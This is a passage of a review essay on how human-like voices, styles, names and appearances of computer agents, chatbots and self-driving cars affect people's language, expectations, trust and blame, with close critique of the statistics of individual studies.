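How much people copy a partner's grammar may be a poor measure of what they believe about that partner. In 2003 Branigan and colleagues tried the typed game with sentences like those about the waitress. Players copied a supposed computer more than a supposed person only when their picture called for the verb that the partner had just used. When the verb changed, they copied both equally. A repeated verb may make people notice that the sentence can be built in two ways, and people can't deliberately choose a form they haven't noticed. Cowan and colleagues changed the verb every time in Experiment 1, and both the colour and the shape every time in Experiment 2. This isolated the grammar, but it also reproduced the condition in which beliefs had made no difference in the 2003 study.

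If that were the whole explanation, the voice should still affect how much people copy their partner's words. *Does voice anthropomorphism affect lexical alignment in speech-based human-computer dialogue?* (Cowan and Branigan, 2015) tested this with a spoken Wizard of Oz game. Speakers tended very strongly to reuse their partner's words, whether the partner was a person or a computer, and the human-likeness of the voice did not affect this. Cowan and Branigan suggest that automatic copying may explain this result too. Or people may have copied so much with every partner that there was little room for them to copy a weaker-seeming one more.

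The null result for words makes it more plausible that a voice can change ratings without changing how people speak. Players can read in a bad review on a start-up screen that a computer is limited, but they have to infer it from a flat voice. People asked to rate an imaginary computer will make that inference because they have nothing else to go on, while players busy matching pictures may never think about it. The partner also understood everything, so players had no reason to worry about its ability.

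Cowan and colleagues think the last point cannot account for their results. They argue that a player who believed the partner understood both forms equally well would have settled on one of them, instead of switching from turn to turn as the partner did. This is a good argument that something automatic produced the copying they observed. But a robotic voice might still have produced more copying if the partner had sometimes failed. Flawless performance also can't be the full explanation, because the computer with the "basic" start-up screen never failed either, and players still treated it as limited.

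### Later evidence

An experiment on accents shows that people's beliefs about a talking computer can affect the words they choose, even when the computer hasn't used those words itself. In *What's in an accent?* (Cowan, Doyle and colleagues, 2019), 34 people, nearly all Irish, named pictures for a human or computer partner with an Irish or American accent. Some of the objects have different names in the two countries, such as "lift" and "elevator", and the partner never said either name during the game. Seven of the 18 pictures worked well enough to analyse. For these, players used the American word 23.8% of the time with an American-accented partner and 8.9% with an Irish-accented one (p = 0.024), and the effect did not differ reliably between human and computer partners.

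Automatic copying cannot explain this, so players must have been thinking about which words their partner would know. But the experimenters had told them the partner's nationality and shown them both lists of words beforehand, so the accent may have added little to what they already knew. Beliefs about a partner's vocabulary also bear directly on which word to use, whereas believing that a computer is "more advanced" doesn't help a speaker choose between "the waitress the apple" and "the apple to the waitress".

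In a virtual reality study, people copied grammar more from the more human-like of two avatars, contrary to the prediction. Heyselaar, Hagoort and Segaert (2015), in *In dialogue with an avatar*, had Dutch speakers describe pictures to two animated women, and told them that both were speech-recognition programs. One had natural intonation and facial expressions. The other had the same recorded speech with its pitch flattened, a blank stare and a mouth that opened and closed in a loop. The 48 people in the analysis increased their use of passive sentences by 9.5 percentage points after hearing one from the human-like avatar, and by 3.7 points after hearing one from the other (p = 0.033).

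On the belief account, people should have helped the machine-like avatar more. They may instead have paid it less attention or felt less inclined to be sociable towards it. They also rated it 4.5 out of 6 for ease of understanding, compared with 5.6 for the human-like avatar. Flattening the pitch of a single recording tests intonation directly, which the studies of human readers did not do, but the face changed at the same time, so the result can't be attributed to the voice. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat copying as a simple measure of how capable people think a partner is. If people copy weak partners to help them and lifelike partners because they engage with them more, a human-like voice could reduce copying for the first reason and increase it for the second, leaving the total unchanged.

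People also copy the words of recent chatbots. In an experiment with 496 people, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that speakers used a particular word 61% of the time when the AI had used it, and 17% when the AI had used a synonym. When they later chose which of two words they preferred, they picked the AI's word on 63% of trials. This later preference fits the automatic account better, because people had no need to help a partner when making that choice. The experiment did not compare voices or beliefs about the system's ability, so it can't show whether either affects how much people copy.

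Cowan's *Let's Talk about Dialogue*, a short paper on the two null results, proposes that beliefs about a partner may guide speech mainly after an error has revealed the partner's limits, or when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, as in an emergency. Testing this requires a partner that sometimes fails. In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023) built a conversational agent that in one version understood only the words it had used itself. Researchers could give a similar agent a robotic voice for some players and a human-like one for others, and ask each player beforehand how many of their descriptions it would understand. This would measure belief and behaviour in the same people. Unlike the picture-matching game, it would also produce a success rate below 100% to compare with their expectations.

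## A railway information agent that wrote like a person

Cowan's proposal calls for a partner that sometimes fails, and a Dutch experiment had already used one. Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2014), in *Inferring Capabilities of Intelligent Agents from their External Traits*, gave students an online agent that answered questions about train travel. They varied how human the agent seemed and, separately, how much it could understand. Users typed questions and read the replies, so the experiment concerns appearance and conversational style, not voice. Because the experimenters had decided what the agent could do, they could tell when a user asked for more.

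### Three versions of the agent and two levels of ability

The participants were 92 university students from across the Netherlands. Each had four tasks, such as finding out whether they would need to change trains between Eindhoven and Tilburg. They thought the system was automatic, but an experimenter read every request and replied according to a strict protocol, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

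The agent came in three versions:

- a computer-like version, which looked and wrote like a computer
- a human-like version, which looked and wrote like a person
- a human-like version with references, which also used expressions such as "that trip" or "there" in its own messages, as if it could follow them in the user's messages too

Each version ran on either a strong or a weak system. If a student asked for the next train from Eindhoven to Tilburg and then typed "and when does that one arrive?", the strong system could work out which train "that one" was, as a station clerk would. The weak system could process only simple requests that were complete in themselves, so the student would have to rephrase the question to name the train and stations, for example "When does the 10:02 from Eindhoven arrive in Tilburg?"

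An agent's style could therefore lead people to expect more than the system could do. The human-like version with references might write "that trip" but fail to understand a student who used the same phrase in reply.

Students found the strong system easier to use. They needed 2.38 requests per task with it, compared with 3.32 with the weak one, and were more satisfied (31.47 against 24.07 on a standard questionnaire about software). Each task took 211 seconds with the strong system and 185 with the weak one, a difference that could be due to chance. That works out to roughly 89 seconds per request with the strong system and 56 with the weak one. Students may have written longer requests to the strong system, or the experimenter may have needed more time to interpret them.

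### The use image

Knijnenburg and Willemsen explain users' behaviour through the use image, a person's mental picture of how a system works and what it will accept. They take the idea from the design researcher Donald Norman, who wrote in 1986 that users have to work out how to make a system do what they want and, from its output, whether it has done so. A good use image helps with both tasks.

People can build this picture of a ticket machine piece by piece. One button sets the destination, another the date, and a third prints the ticket. Someone who misunderstands the date button can still use the other two. Knijnenburg and Willemsen call such a use image compositional, because it is the sum of what the user believes about each part.

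An agent that accepts free text has no buttons to show users what it can do. Knijnenburg and Willemsen argue that users therefore form a single impression of the agent's intelligence from everything about it, and infer its abilities from that impression. They call this an integrated use image. If the agent seems human, users assume it can do what humans can do, including things nothing on the screen suggests.

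Integrated use images have an advantage for complicated systems. A conventional interface needs another button or menu for each new function, whereas people who treat an agent like a person immediately have some idea of how to ask for hundreds of things. But the designer loses control over what they ask for. If use images are integrated, a friendly face and full sentences may be enough to make people try writing "that trip" to an agent that can't interpret it, even if the agent never uses the phrase itself. If use images were compositional, the company could solve this problem by keeping the phrase out of the agent's messages.

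### What students asked of the strong system

To find out what people would try, Knijnenburg and Willemsen compared the three versions among the 59 students who had the strong system. They counted two kinds of behaviour. The first was treating the agent like a person, which students showed by writing longer requests, using correct grammar and referring to themselves as "I" or "me". The second was relying on abilities that people have and computers usually lacked at the time, which students showed by referring to times, places or earlier questions, or by asking several questions at once.

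Students wrote longer, more grammatical requests to the more human-like versions and referred to themselves more often. These results are weak evidence of what the students believed about the agent, because people copy a partner's language, as the picture-matching games showed. A student who reads full sentences may write full sentences back without concluding anything about the agent's intelligence.

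References such as "that trip" are more informative because the human-like version without references never wrote them, so students who used them with that version can't have been copying it. Students should use more references with both human-like versions if use images are integrated, but only with the version that used references itself if use images are compositional.

Students relied on human abilities more with the two human-like versions than with the computer-like one (p < 0.05), and the two human-like versions did not differ significantly from each other. Knijnenburg and Willemsen conclude that this result rules out a compositional use image.

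That conclusion is too strong. Their test compared the computer-like version with the other two combined. Suppose students made 2.0 such attempts per task with the computer-like version, 2.0 with the human-like version and 2.6 with the version that used references. The last two would average 2.3, and the test might well detect a difference from 2.0 even though a human appearance alone had no effect. The lack of a significant difference between those two versions doesn't rule this out, because each had only about 20 students. Knijnenburg and Willemsen report a higher average for the human-like version than for the computer-like one, which fits their account, but they give no separate test of that difference.

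The effect also added to something students already did. The chart of these attempts starts at 1.6 per task, so students averaged more than one and a half even with the computer-like version. The count included explicit as well as implicit references, so the weak system may have been able to process some of them.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of appearance and writing style, because the human-like version both looked and wrote like a person. The picture, the sentences or both could have encouraged students to try more. The sentences matter most for a voice assistant without a face, but a designer can't tell from these results how much they contributed.

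### What happened with the weak system

Knijnenburg and Willemsen use the term "overestimation effect" for the loss of usability that follows when an agent seems more capable than it is. They found two signs of it among the 33 students who used the weak system.

First, students sped up more with the computer-like version. The time they needed fell by 108.56 seconds between the first task and the last, compared with 40.12 and 25.89 seconds for the two human-like versions (p < 0.05). According to Knijnenburg's account of the project, *Human-like Agents*, users of the computer-like version learned much faster that the system was limited and changed their requests to suit it.

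But a larger fall in time does not necessarily mean better performance. If, for example, students had taken 280 seconds over the first task with the computer-like version and 200 with a human-like one, falls of 108.56 and 40.12 seconds would have left them at about 171 and 160 seconds on the last task, and the human-like version would have been quicker on both tasks. The 2014 paper gives the falls but not the starting times. Only ten students used the computer-like version on the weak system, so one student who lost seven minutes on the first task would have added about 40 seconds to the average fall.

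For the weak system, the paper also doesn't break down satisfaction or the number of requests by version. Both figures would help, because students who kept typing requests the system couldn't process should have needed more requests and been less satisfied.

The other sign was that 5 of the 23 students with a human-like version quit the experiment, while none of the 10 with the computer-like version did. Knijnenburg says the five quit before performing any tasks, and attributes this to confusion when the system could not handle their input. Knijnenburg and Willemsen call the dropouts "strong evidence" of overestimation.

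A short calculation shows why they are not strong evidence on their own. Suppose the version made no difference, and the same five students would have quit whichever one they had. The chance that all five would happen to be among the 23 with a human-like version is the number of ways to choose five people from 23, divided by the number of ways to choose five from all 33:

C(23, 5) / C(33, 5) = 33,649 / 237,336 ≈ 0.14

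A split this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in seven. Across the whole weak group, 15% of students quit. At that rate, one or two of the ten computer-like users would be expected to quit, so it is not very surprising that none did. With three times as many students and the same proportions (15 of 69 quitting against none of 30), the probability would be about 0.003, and the result would be hard to dismiss.

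The dropouts complicate the comparison of times, because the figures for the human-like versions come only from students who finished the tasks. If the five who quit were the ones struggling most, the human-like versions would have looked even worse had they stayed.

The explanation combines results from two groups of students. Those with the strong system tried more human abilities when the agent seemed human, and those with the weak system learned more slowly and sometimes quit. Knijnenburg and Willemsen report the attempts only for the strong system, where they succeeded, so we can't tell whether the second group failed because they tried the same things. Success may have encouraged students with the strong system to make more attempts, and students with the weak system may have stopped after one or two failures. Counting the rejected requests in each weak version would show whether they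 caused the trouble.

No one asked the students what they thought the agent could do, either. Their beliefs have to be inferred from their requests, and a person may type "and when does that one arrive?" out of habit or to see what happens. The experiment comes closer to testing overestimation than the voice studies do, because the system had known limits that some users ran into, but it doesn't provide an expected success rate to compare with the actual one.

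*Inferring capabilities of intelligent agents from their external traits* (2016), the journal article that followed, draws the same conclusions but uses the term "mental model" instead of "use image". According to the article, overestimation "severely reduces the usability" of agents that look human but lack human abilities. The 2014 figures make a loss of usability plausible, but they are too uncertain to show that it is severe.

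### Use images of newer agents

Current chatbots have no trouble with "that one", so the failure in the Dutch experiment has largely disappeared. People can still misjudge what an agent will do with a request. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people using AI agents for the first time, on practical tasks. Some typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. It is normal to give a colleague the first step and explain the rest later, so these users may have been following a habit from human conversation.

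Their use images don't look very integrated, though. Users learned what the agents could do mainly from the results, by trial and error, and their knowledge remained incomplete and specific to the task. Many hesitated over their requests because they didn't know what would happen. If they had simply assumed that a fluent agent could do whatever a person can, they would probably have started with a fuller picture, even if a wrong one. The study did not vary how human the agents seemed, so it can't show whether a more human-like agent would have given users more confidence.

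### Changing the style of a modern chatbot

Newer experiments on style have many more participants than the Dutch one and use real language models instead of a hidden person. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States used a chatbot called NAVI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to look for an embassy on a map. NAVI was warm and encouraging for 155 participants, and brief and businesslike for 157. Both versions described the same route from the railway station. Participants then picked the embassy from 15 numbered buildings and did not find out whether they were right.

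People were more satisfied with the conversation when they used the friendly version (101.87 compared with 95.86 on a scale from 19 to 133). They also found the embassy more often (in 76% of cases compared with 62%). Style did not significantly affect how natural and human-like people thought the conversation was, or whether they agreed that NAVI had helped them solve the task.

None of these questions is about what NAVI could do. The one about help comes closest, but it concerns a task that was already over, and a person can find a chatbot helpful without expecting it to handle other tasks. The satisfaction questionnaire includes a statement about whether NAVI showed that it understood, but its score is the sum of that answer and 18 others, including one about whether the person and NAVI could laugh together easily.

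The two versions of NAVI also differed in how much help they were told to give. Derner and colleagues told the friendly one to repeat the directions patiently when someone was confused and to make sure the person understood. They told the direct one not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. The extra help could explain the friendly version's higher success rate without any effect of warmth, in which case people had good reason to think better of it.

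Another 158 people had written directions instead of a chatbot, and they succeeded most often. Derner and colleagues suggest that the conversation took effort that a simple map task didn't require. But the written directions also included details that both chatbots gave only when asked, such as that the right church is the tallest and the right castle has four towers. Someone who wrongly assumed that NAVI would provide everything important without being asked could easily end up at the wrong castle, but the experiment didn't measure whether people believed this.

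People who used chatbots more often were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy. Derner and colleagues think frequent users may rely on a chatbot's guidance and check it less against the map. The finding comes from one of many comparisons, and its p-value of 0.04 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

The friendly style also did not lead people to write longer or more messages, whereas the Dutch students had written longer requests to the human-like agents. The two versions of NAVI differed less from each other than the Dutch students' agents did, since both wrote ordinary sentences and appeared with the same robot icon.

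*Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their "thinking" before they answer, did collect comments about ability. One version showed the kind of reasoning an expert might use. Participants who brought it personal problems described it as "competent" and "logical", and thought it understood the content and context of what they had told it. Others found it cold, and some felt so dismissed that they were less willing to follow its suggestions. An agent can therefore seem capable and still discourage people from taking its advice. The comments don't show whether the chatbot understood people's problems as well as they believed.

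In the largest experiment, participants did rate the chatbot's competence and intelligence, and the humanlike features had no significant effect on either rating. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. They changed two groups of features. The first was a human name and emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The second was social behaviour, including warmth, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style.

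With both groups of features, the chatbot scored 0.386 points higher (margin of error about ±0.14) on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like than with neither. Each condition had around 600 people, so a similar rise in perceived competence would probably have been visible too. Its absence fits the results of the Partner Modelling Questionnaire, in which ratings of human-likeness and competence were only weakly related.

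The human-like chatbot did not gain more trust overall either. In a game with real stakes, people could entrust it with up to 100 points, and they gave the most and least human-like versions almost exactly the same amount. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people thought the versions were equally competent. People did exchange more messages with the human-like version. Brazilians who had the human-like chatbot said they trusted AI more, while Japanese participants said they trusted AI less when the chatbot had the human name and informal manner without the added warmth. These national differences are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

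An earlier survey by the same team may help explain why competence ratings did not change. After four minutes with GPT-4o, 90% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated it as intelligent or somewhat intelligent. If most people already give a chatbot one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, a name and some warmth can raise its rating only a little. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22.5% how fast it replied, but only 8.8% mentioned intelligence.

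Even the plainest version of GPT-4o wrote fluently in each participant's own language, whereas the Dutch experiment compared an agent that wrote like a computer with one that wrote like a person. The null result for GPT-4o therefore concerns adding personality to fluent conversation, and doesn't show what effect fluent conversation has on its own. A chat about food also gives a chatbot few chances to fail, so people could think it competent at that without knowing how it would handle a missed train connection.

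## A simulated self-driving car with a name and a voice

Someone who overrates a self-driving car may stop watching the road, which is far more dangerous than overrating a chatbot's knowledge of food. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether people trust a self-driving car more when it has a name, a gender and a voice. They reasoned that a car that seems able to think and sense its surroundings should also seem better at driving, just as people would rather have an attentive taxi driver than an absent-minded one.

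### Three cars and a staged crash

The 100 participants, whose average age was 26, sat in a driving simulator. The experimenter assigned each of them at random to one of three cars:

- a normal car, which they drove themselves
- an unnamed self-driving car, which could control its own steering and speed
- the same self-driving car with the name Iris, a female identity and recordings of a human voice

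People in both self-driving cars heard a commentary that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and explained what was about to happen. In the unnamed car, the experimenter delivered it from a script. Iris, the named car, played recordings that followed the same script, with changes to suit the new speaker.

Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. After the first, they answered questions about the car. Four were about its mind, covering how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, predict events and plan a route. Eight were about trust, including how confident people were that the car would drive the next course safely and how willing they were to give up control to it. Another four measured how much people liked the car.

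On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Only one person, who was driving the normal car, avoided the crash. Waytz and colleagues expected people who trusted their car to stay calmer. They compared each person's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the collision with an earlier baseline, and 42 students rated how startled the participants looked in videos. Participants then rated how responsible the car, its designers and its manufacturer were, and how severely each should suffer for a similar accident in the real world.

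### How Iris compared with the unnamed car

The mind scores in the table run from 0 to 10. The other scores are averages of standardised measures, where 0 is the average across all participants. The last column gives *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Measure | Normal car | Unnamed self-driving car | Iris | Iris against the unnamed car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
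| Mind | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | higher, d = 0.65 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | higher, d = 0.48 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | no significant difference, p = 0.14 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | higher, d = 0.68 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | lower, d = 0.44 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | no significant difference, p = 0.55 |

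These values of *d* are probably too small, though this doesn't affect the p-values. They match the formula d = 2t/√df, where *t* is the gap divided by its standard error and *df*, the degrees of freedom, is 96 or 97. That formula is for two equal groups, but *df* here is based on all three groups. With about 33 people per group, the right formula is d = t × √(2/33), which gives roughly 0.79 for mind, 0.58 for overall trust, 0.83 for calmness and 0.54 for blame.

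The result for overall trust depends heavily on how people reacted to the crash. The score averages ten measures, eight from the questionnaire and two from the crash (heart rate and startle). Iris's advantage was 0.23 on the questionnaire and 0.74 on the crash measures, so the overall gap is approximately:

(8 × 0.23 + 2 × 0.74) / 10 ≈ 0.33

The two crash measures make up a fifth of the score but account for about 45% of the gap. On the questionnaire alone, the margin of error was about 0.3 either way, so Iris could have raised self-reported trust by anywhere from zero to half a point. The car's ability to drive itself raised self-reported trust by 0.78.

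Calmness is also an uncertain sign of trust. People reported far more trust in the unnamed self-driving car than in the normal one, yet they were no calmer when it crashed. Heart rate and startle correlated at only 0.28, so they shared about 8% of their variation. Iris may have calmed people for a reason unrelated to how the car drove. For instance, people may be tenser when a researcher talks to them than when they listen to a recording. The results for liking do suggest that the effect wasn't simply due to people liking Iris.

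### Three cues and a change of speaker

Waytz and colleagues tested a self-driving car with no name, gender or voice and one with all three, so they can't say which feature mattered or whether people responded only to the combination. The gender of a voice may have its own effect. According to the University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025), a news report on a later study, people trusted an automated car more when its voice matched their own, particularly in gender. In the Waytz study, Iris always had a female voice, and 52 of the 100 participants were women.

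The experiment also did not compare a human voice with a robotic one, or with silence. Both self-driving groups heard a person speak nearly the same words, but the words seemed to come from the experimenter in one group and from the car, Iris, in the other. A passenger who hears Iris warn that traffic is about to slow down has some reason to rate the car as better at anticipating events, whereas the same warning from an experimenter suggests that the experimenter knows what is coming. The recordings played at predetermined times, so they were no evidence that the car could sense anything, but passengers could easily have thought they were.

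If this explanation is right, a human-like voice may not be necessary for the effect. An unnamed car that spoke Iris's lines in a flat synthetic voice would also seem to know what was coming. If passengers rated it as highly as Iris, the effect would come from what the car appeared to know rather than how human it seemed.

### Mind ratings and the explanation of trust

Waytz and colleagues present their four mind questions as a measure of anthropomorphism, but the questions also measure perceived capability. Planning a route and anticipating traffic are parts of driving, and someone could believe a satellite navigation system can plan a route without thinking it has a mind. Iris's 1.44-point advantage on these questions is therefore the experiment's best evidence that the cues made the car seem more capable.

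The overlap weakens the claim that people trusted Iris because she seemed to have a mind. A passenger who thinks a car is good at anticipating traffic will be more confident that it will drive safely. Mind ratings would then correlate with trust even if everyone thought of the car as just a good machine.

To test their explanation, Waytz and colleagues used a mediation analysis, the method that Schroeder and Epley applied to pitch. Here the indirect effect, *a* × *b*, is the part of the cars' effect on trust that passed through the mind ratings, and *a* is the change in those ratings from one car to the next. The researchers coded the normal car as 0, the unnamed self-driving car as 1 and Iris as 2. With three groups of equal size, the slope of a straight line through these points depends only on the two ends:

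a = (7.30 − 2.63) / 2 ≈ 2.3 points per step

This equation does not include the unnamed car's score of 5.86. If passengers had rated that car at 7.30, the same as Iris, the name, gender and voice would have made no difference to how much mind they saw, but *a* would still be 2.3. The analysis found a reliable indirect effect, but this could be largely because people correctly think a self-driving car is better at driving itself than a normal car is. Analyzing only the two self-driving groups would better test whether mind ratings explain the effect of Iris's human-like features.

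### More trust in an equally capable car

Iris and the unnamed car had the same self-driving features, so better driving can't explain why people trusted Iris more. For the same reason, the two groups' average levels of trust could not both have matched the car's ability. But the experiment can't show whether Iris's passengers trusted the car too much or the other group trusted it too little, because nobody compared how well the car drove with what people expected.

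As with the hypothetical kitchen assistant, whether the higher expectations were more accurate depends on how well the car drove. The question about confidence in the next course comes closest to a forecast, but the experimenters had arranged for that course to end in a crash, so the outcome is not evidence of how often the car would normally crash.

Overtrust might also show in behaviour, for example if passengers stopped watching the road. On the second course, people in the unnamed car looked away from the road 2.8% of the time and people with Iris 2.7%, so there is no sign that Iris made people careless. However, both groups looked away so little that a small effect would be hard to detect. A longer journey with a tempting distraction, such as a phone, would be a better test.

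Waytz and colleagues were more concerned about people refusing to use a competent car. General Motors helped fund the work. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that carmakers' main challenge is getting people to use the technology rather than designing it. Human-like features could help if a car drives well and people are needlessly afraid of it. But the same increase in trust could be dangerous in a car that needs a driver to take over at short notice.

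### Blame when a talking car crashes

Participants blamed the unnamed self-driving car and its makers more than the normal car and its makers, which makes sense because a normal car makes no decisions. They blamed Iris less than the unnamed car. Waytz and colleagues explain this by comparing Iris to a trusted human driver. If another car hits a driver whom people consider competent, they are more likely to blame the other driver.

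High expectations could also increase blame, because people may think an exceptionally able car should have avoided the crash. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. A name may narrow the gap between moral judgements of self-driving cars and of human drivers, as *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell) found with a car called Alina.

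In *"Warning!" Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants*, Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect on blame in three online experiments. British participants watched an animation from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. As the car overtook a stopped bus, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the bus and the car could not stop in time. In some versions, an assistant called Avia described the journey, saying either "I" or "the vehicle" in the same synthetic voice. In others, nobody spoke. Half of the versions showed a small humanoid robot on the dashboard.

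In the first experiment, with 296 people, viewers blamed the car less when Avia said "the vehicle" than when nobody spoke (p = 0.002). Saying "I" did not reliably reduce blame, and the robot made no difference to blame or to any of three measures of trust. Some viewers complained that the car seemed too keen to overtake, so the researchers gave Avia more cautious lines in a second experiment, with 199 people. On one 100-point trust question, the version that said "I" scored 17.64 points higher with the robot than without it, but the robot had no reliable overall benefit on the two longer trust scales. Viewers blamed the car most when the robot was there but silent.

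In the third experiment, 192 people first watched the car deal safely with four buses. Their trust rose after each one and fell sharply after the crash. Neither the robot nor the wording had a reliable effect on blame or on any measure of trust after the accident. Avia's perceived competence rose and fell in a similar way, with no reliable difference between a robot and a voice alone. *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier report on 147 people by Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, had found weak evidence that wording might matter. Perceived competence averaged 268 out of 600 when Avia said "I", compared with 207 when it said "the vehicle" and 223 when nobody spoke (p = 0.057).

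These results don't necessarily contradict those for Iris. Waytz and colleagues made the other driver clearly responsible, so they expected people to blame Iris less. In the animation, the self-driving car hit a pedestrian while overtaking a bus, and viewers blamed the car about as much as the pedestrian or more. They may have thought a good driver would have waited behind the bus. If so, thinking of the car as a good driver would not excuse it. The comparisons also differ, because Iris's passengers heard a recorded human voice, while Avia's voice was always synthetic.

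Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that viewers may have expected Avia to prevent the accident, although it had no connection to the controls. One viewer found it disconcerting that the robot "took its eyes off the road" when it turned to speak, despite knowing that it didn't see with those eyes. If many viewers expected Avia to step in, they overestimated what it could do, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they thought it could intervene.

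### Later assistants in cars

More recent experiments give little support to the idea that a more human-like assistant makes a car seem more competent. For example, *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared a ChatGPT-based assistant that could talk freely with drivers with one that had only scripted lines. Drivers felt more emotional trust in the ChatGPT version (3.77 compared with 2.63), but cognitive trust, which usually means confidence in a system's ability and reliability, was almost the same for both (4.82 compared with 4.64). Free conversation did not reliably raise cognitive trust, even though it gave the assistant an extra ability as well as a more human style.

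*Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* (Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2023) used a driving simulator to compare a car without an assistant, one with a voice assistant and one whose assistant also had a visible form. Participants' ratings did not differ reliably between the three once the test drives began. Drivers had to take back control twice during these drives, once with 60 seconds' warning and once with only 10 after a sensor failed. The assistant stated its limits, with lines such as "I won't be able to drive in 60 s". Iris's passengers, by contrast, saw no such failure before they rated their trust.

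People can even trust a car less when they see more of a mind in it. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) describes an experiment in which a car's assistant called drivers by name, expressed emotions, or did both. The 84 participants were more likely to attribute feelings to the car when it did both than when it did only one. But their behaviour showed less trust than when it only expressed emotions, and they found it less useful than with either feature alone. The questions about Iris were mostly about thinking and sensing, which a driver needs, whereas seeming to have feelings may not make a car seem any better at driving.

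*In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025), a systematic review, describes differences in how studies define, build and assess human-likeness in in-car assistants. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, cites the same review as evidence that human-like assistants can make drivers rely too much on a car's automated features.

Hardin's main concern is that the assistant usually isn't the system that drives the car. A passenger might ask why the car braked and get a confident answer from a program that can observe what the car does but has no access to the reason. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that the boundaries between giving directions, explaining hazards and helping with control become less obvious when one assistant does all three, so good advice about a route might make someone trust the car's driving more.

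Giving the two systems separate voices may not be enough. Hardin cites an experiment in which one agent spoke for the driving system and another for the entertainment system, and trust was no different from when a single agent spoke for both. Hardin says nobody has studied how passengers react when they learn that the assistant isn't driving, and proposes telling some passengers this during a simulated journey and measuring their trust before and after. Researchers could also ask passengers beforehand whether the assistant knows why the car brakes and whether it can stop the car. The researchers could check each answer because they would know how the two systems were connected, which was not possible with the ratings of Iris.

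## Experiments that changed only the name or title

The self-driving car Iris had a name, a gender and a voice, so its passengers' ratings don't isolate the effect of the name. A name is the easiest of these cues to change, because a company can rename an assistant without modifying its software.

*Can you tell me about yourself?* (Liu, Xu and Yao, 2023) cites research in which people's names affected how intelligent, popular and competent others thought they were. Technology companies choose names with such associations in mind. Amazon's "Alexa" alludes to the Library of Alexandria, a symbol of knowledge, whereas Google chose the plainer "Google Assistant". Companies also give similar products different job titles. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) describes two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, Wysa and JoBot, whose makers call one a "coach" and the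 other a "psychologist".

Liu and colleagues tested names, and Yanit tested titles. *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo, 2020) compared a shopping assistant that had a human name with one that had no name. In *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* (Ostrowski, Fu and colleagues, 2022), families addressed the same model of smart speaker as "Alexa" or as "Amazon".

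| Study | Participants | Names or titles compared | Measure of capability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 299 people who read a sample chat | "Sam", "Assistant No.1", "Chatbot" | None | No effect on willingness to disclose or on perceived human-likeness |
| Voorveld and Araujo | 180 people who imagined a dinner party | "Charlie", no name | None | "Charlie" was more persuasive and caused less worry about autonomy |
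| Ostrowski and colleagues | 59 people in 22 families | "Alexa", "Amazon" | Ranking of three devices for competence | "Alexa" seemed more competent |
| Yanit | 915 people in three experiments | "Assistant" against "manager", "teacher" or "analyst" | Rating of competence | The effect of a higher title depended on the task |

### "Sam", "Assistant No.1" and "Chatbot"

Liu and colleagues told participants they were developing a chatbot and wanted opinions on its interface. Everyone read a screenshot of the same conversation, in which the chatbot had one of the three names. The chatbot's purpose was to give health advice for some participants and to provide companionship for others. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to share each of 20 pieces of personal information with the chatbot, such as their age, address and mental state.

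The name made almost no difference to these ratings (p = 0.93), whatever the chatbot's purpose. With about 100 people per name, the margin of error for a difference between two names was roughly half a point, so a large effect is unlikely. The questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect an effect of purpose, since people were more willing to share information with the health adviser (6.49) than with the companion (5.91).

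The researchers also asked how human-like the chatbot seemed, and found no significant difference between the names. The experiment therefore failed to produce the impression it was meant to study. Liu and colleagues expected a human name to encourage disclosure because it would make people respond to the chatbot socially. In its simplest form, this explanation is a product of two quantities:

effect of the name on disclosure = change in human-likeness × extra disclosure per point of human-likeness

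Researchers could conclude that seeming human doesn't affect disclosure only if "Sam" seemed clearly more human than "Chatbot" and people disclosed no more to Sam than to Chatbot. If both names seemed equally human, people would disclose the same amount to each even if human-likeness did affect disclosure. Suppose, for example, that each extra point of human-likeness makes people half a point more willing to disclose. A name that adds two points of human-likeness will then raise disclosure by one point, but a name that adds none will leave it unchanged.

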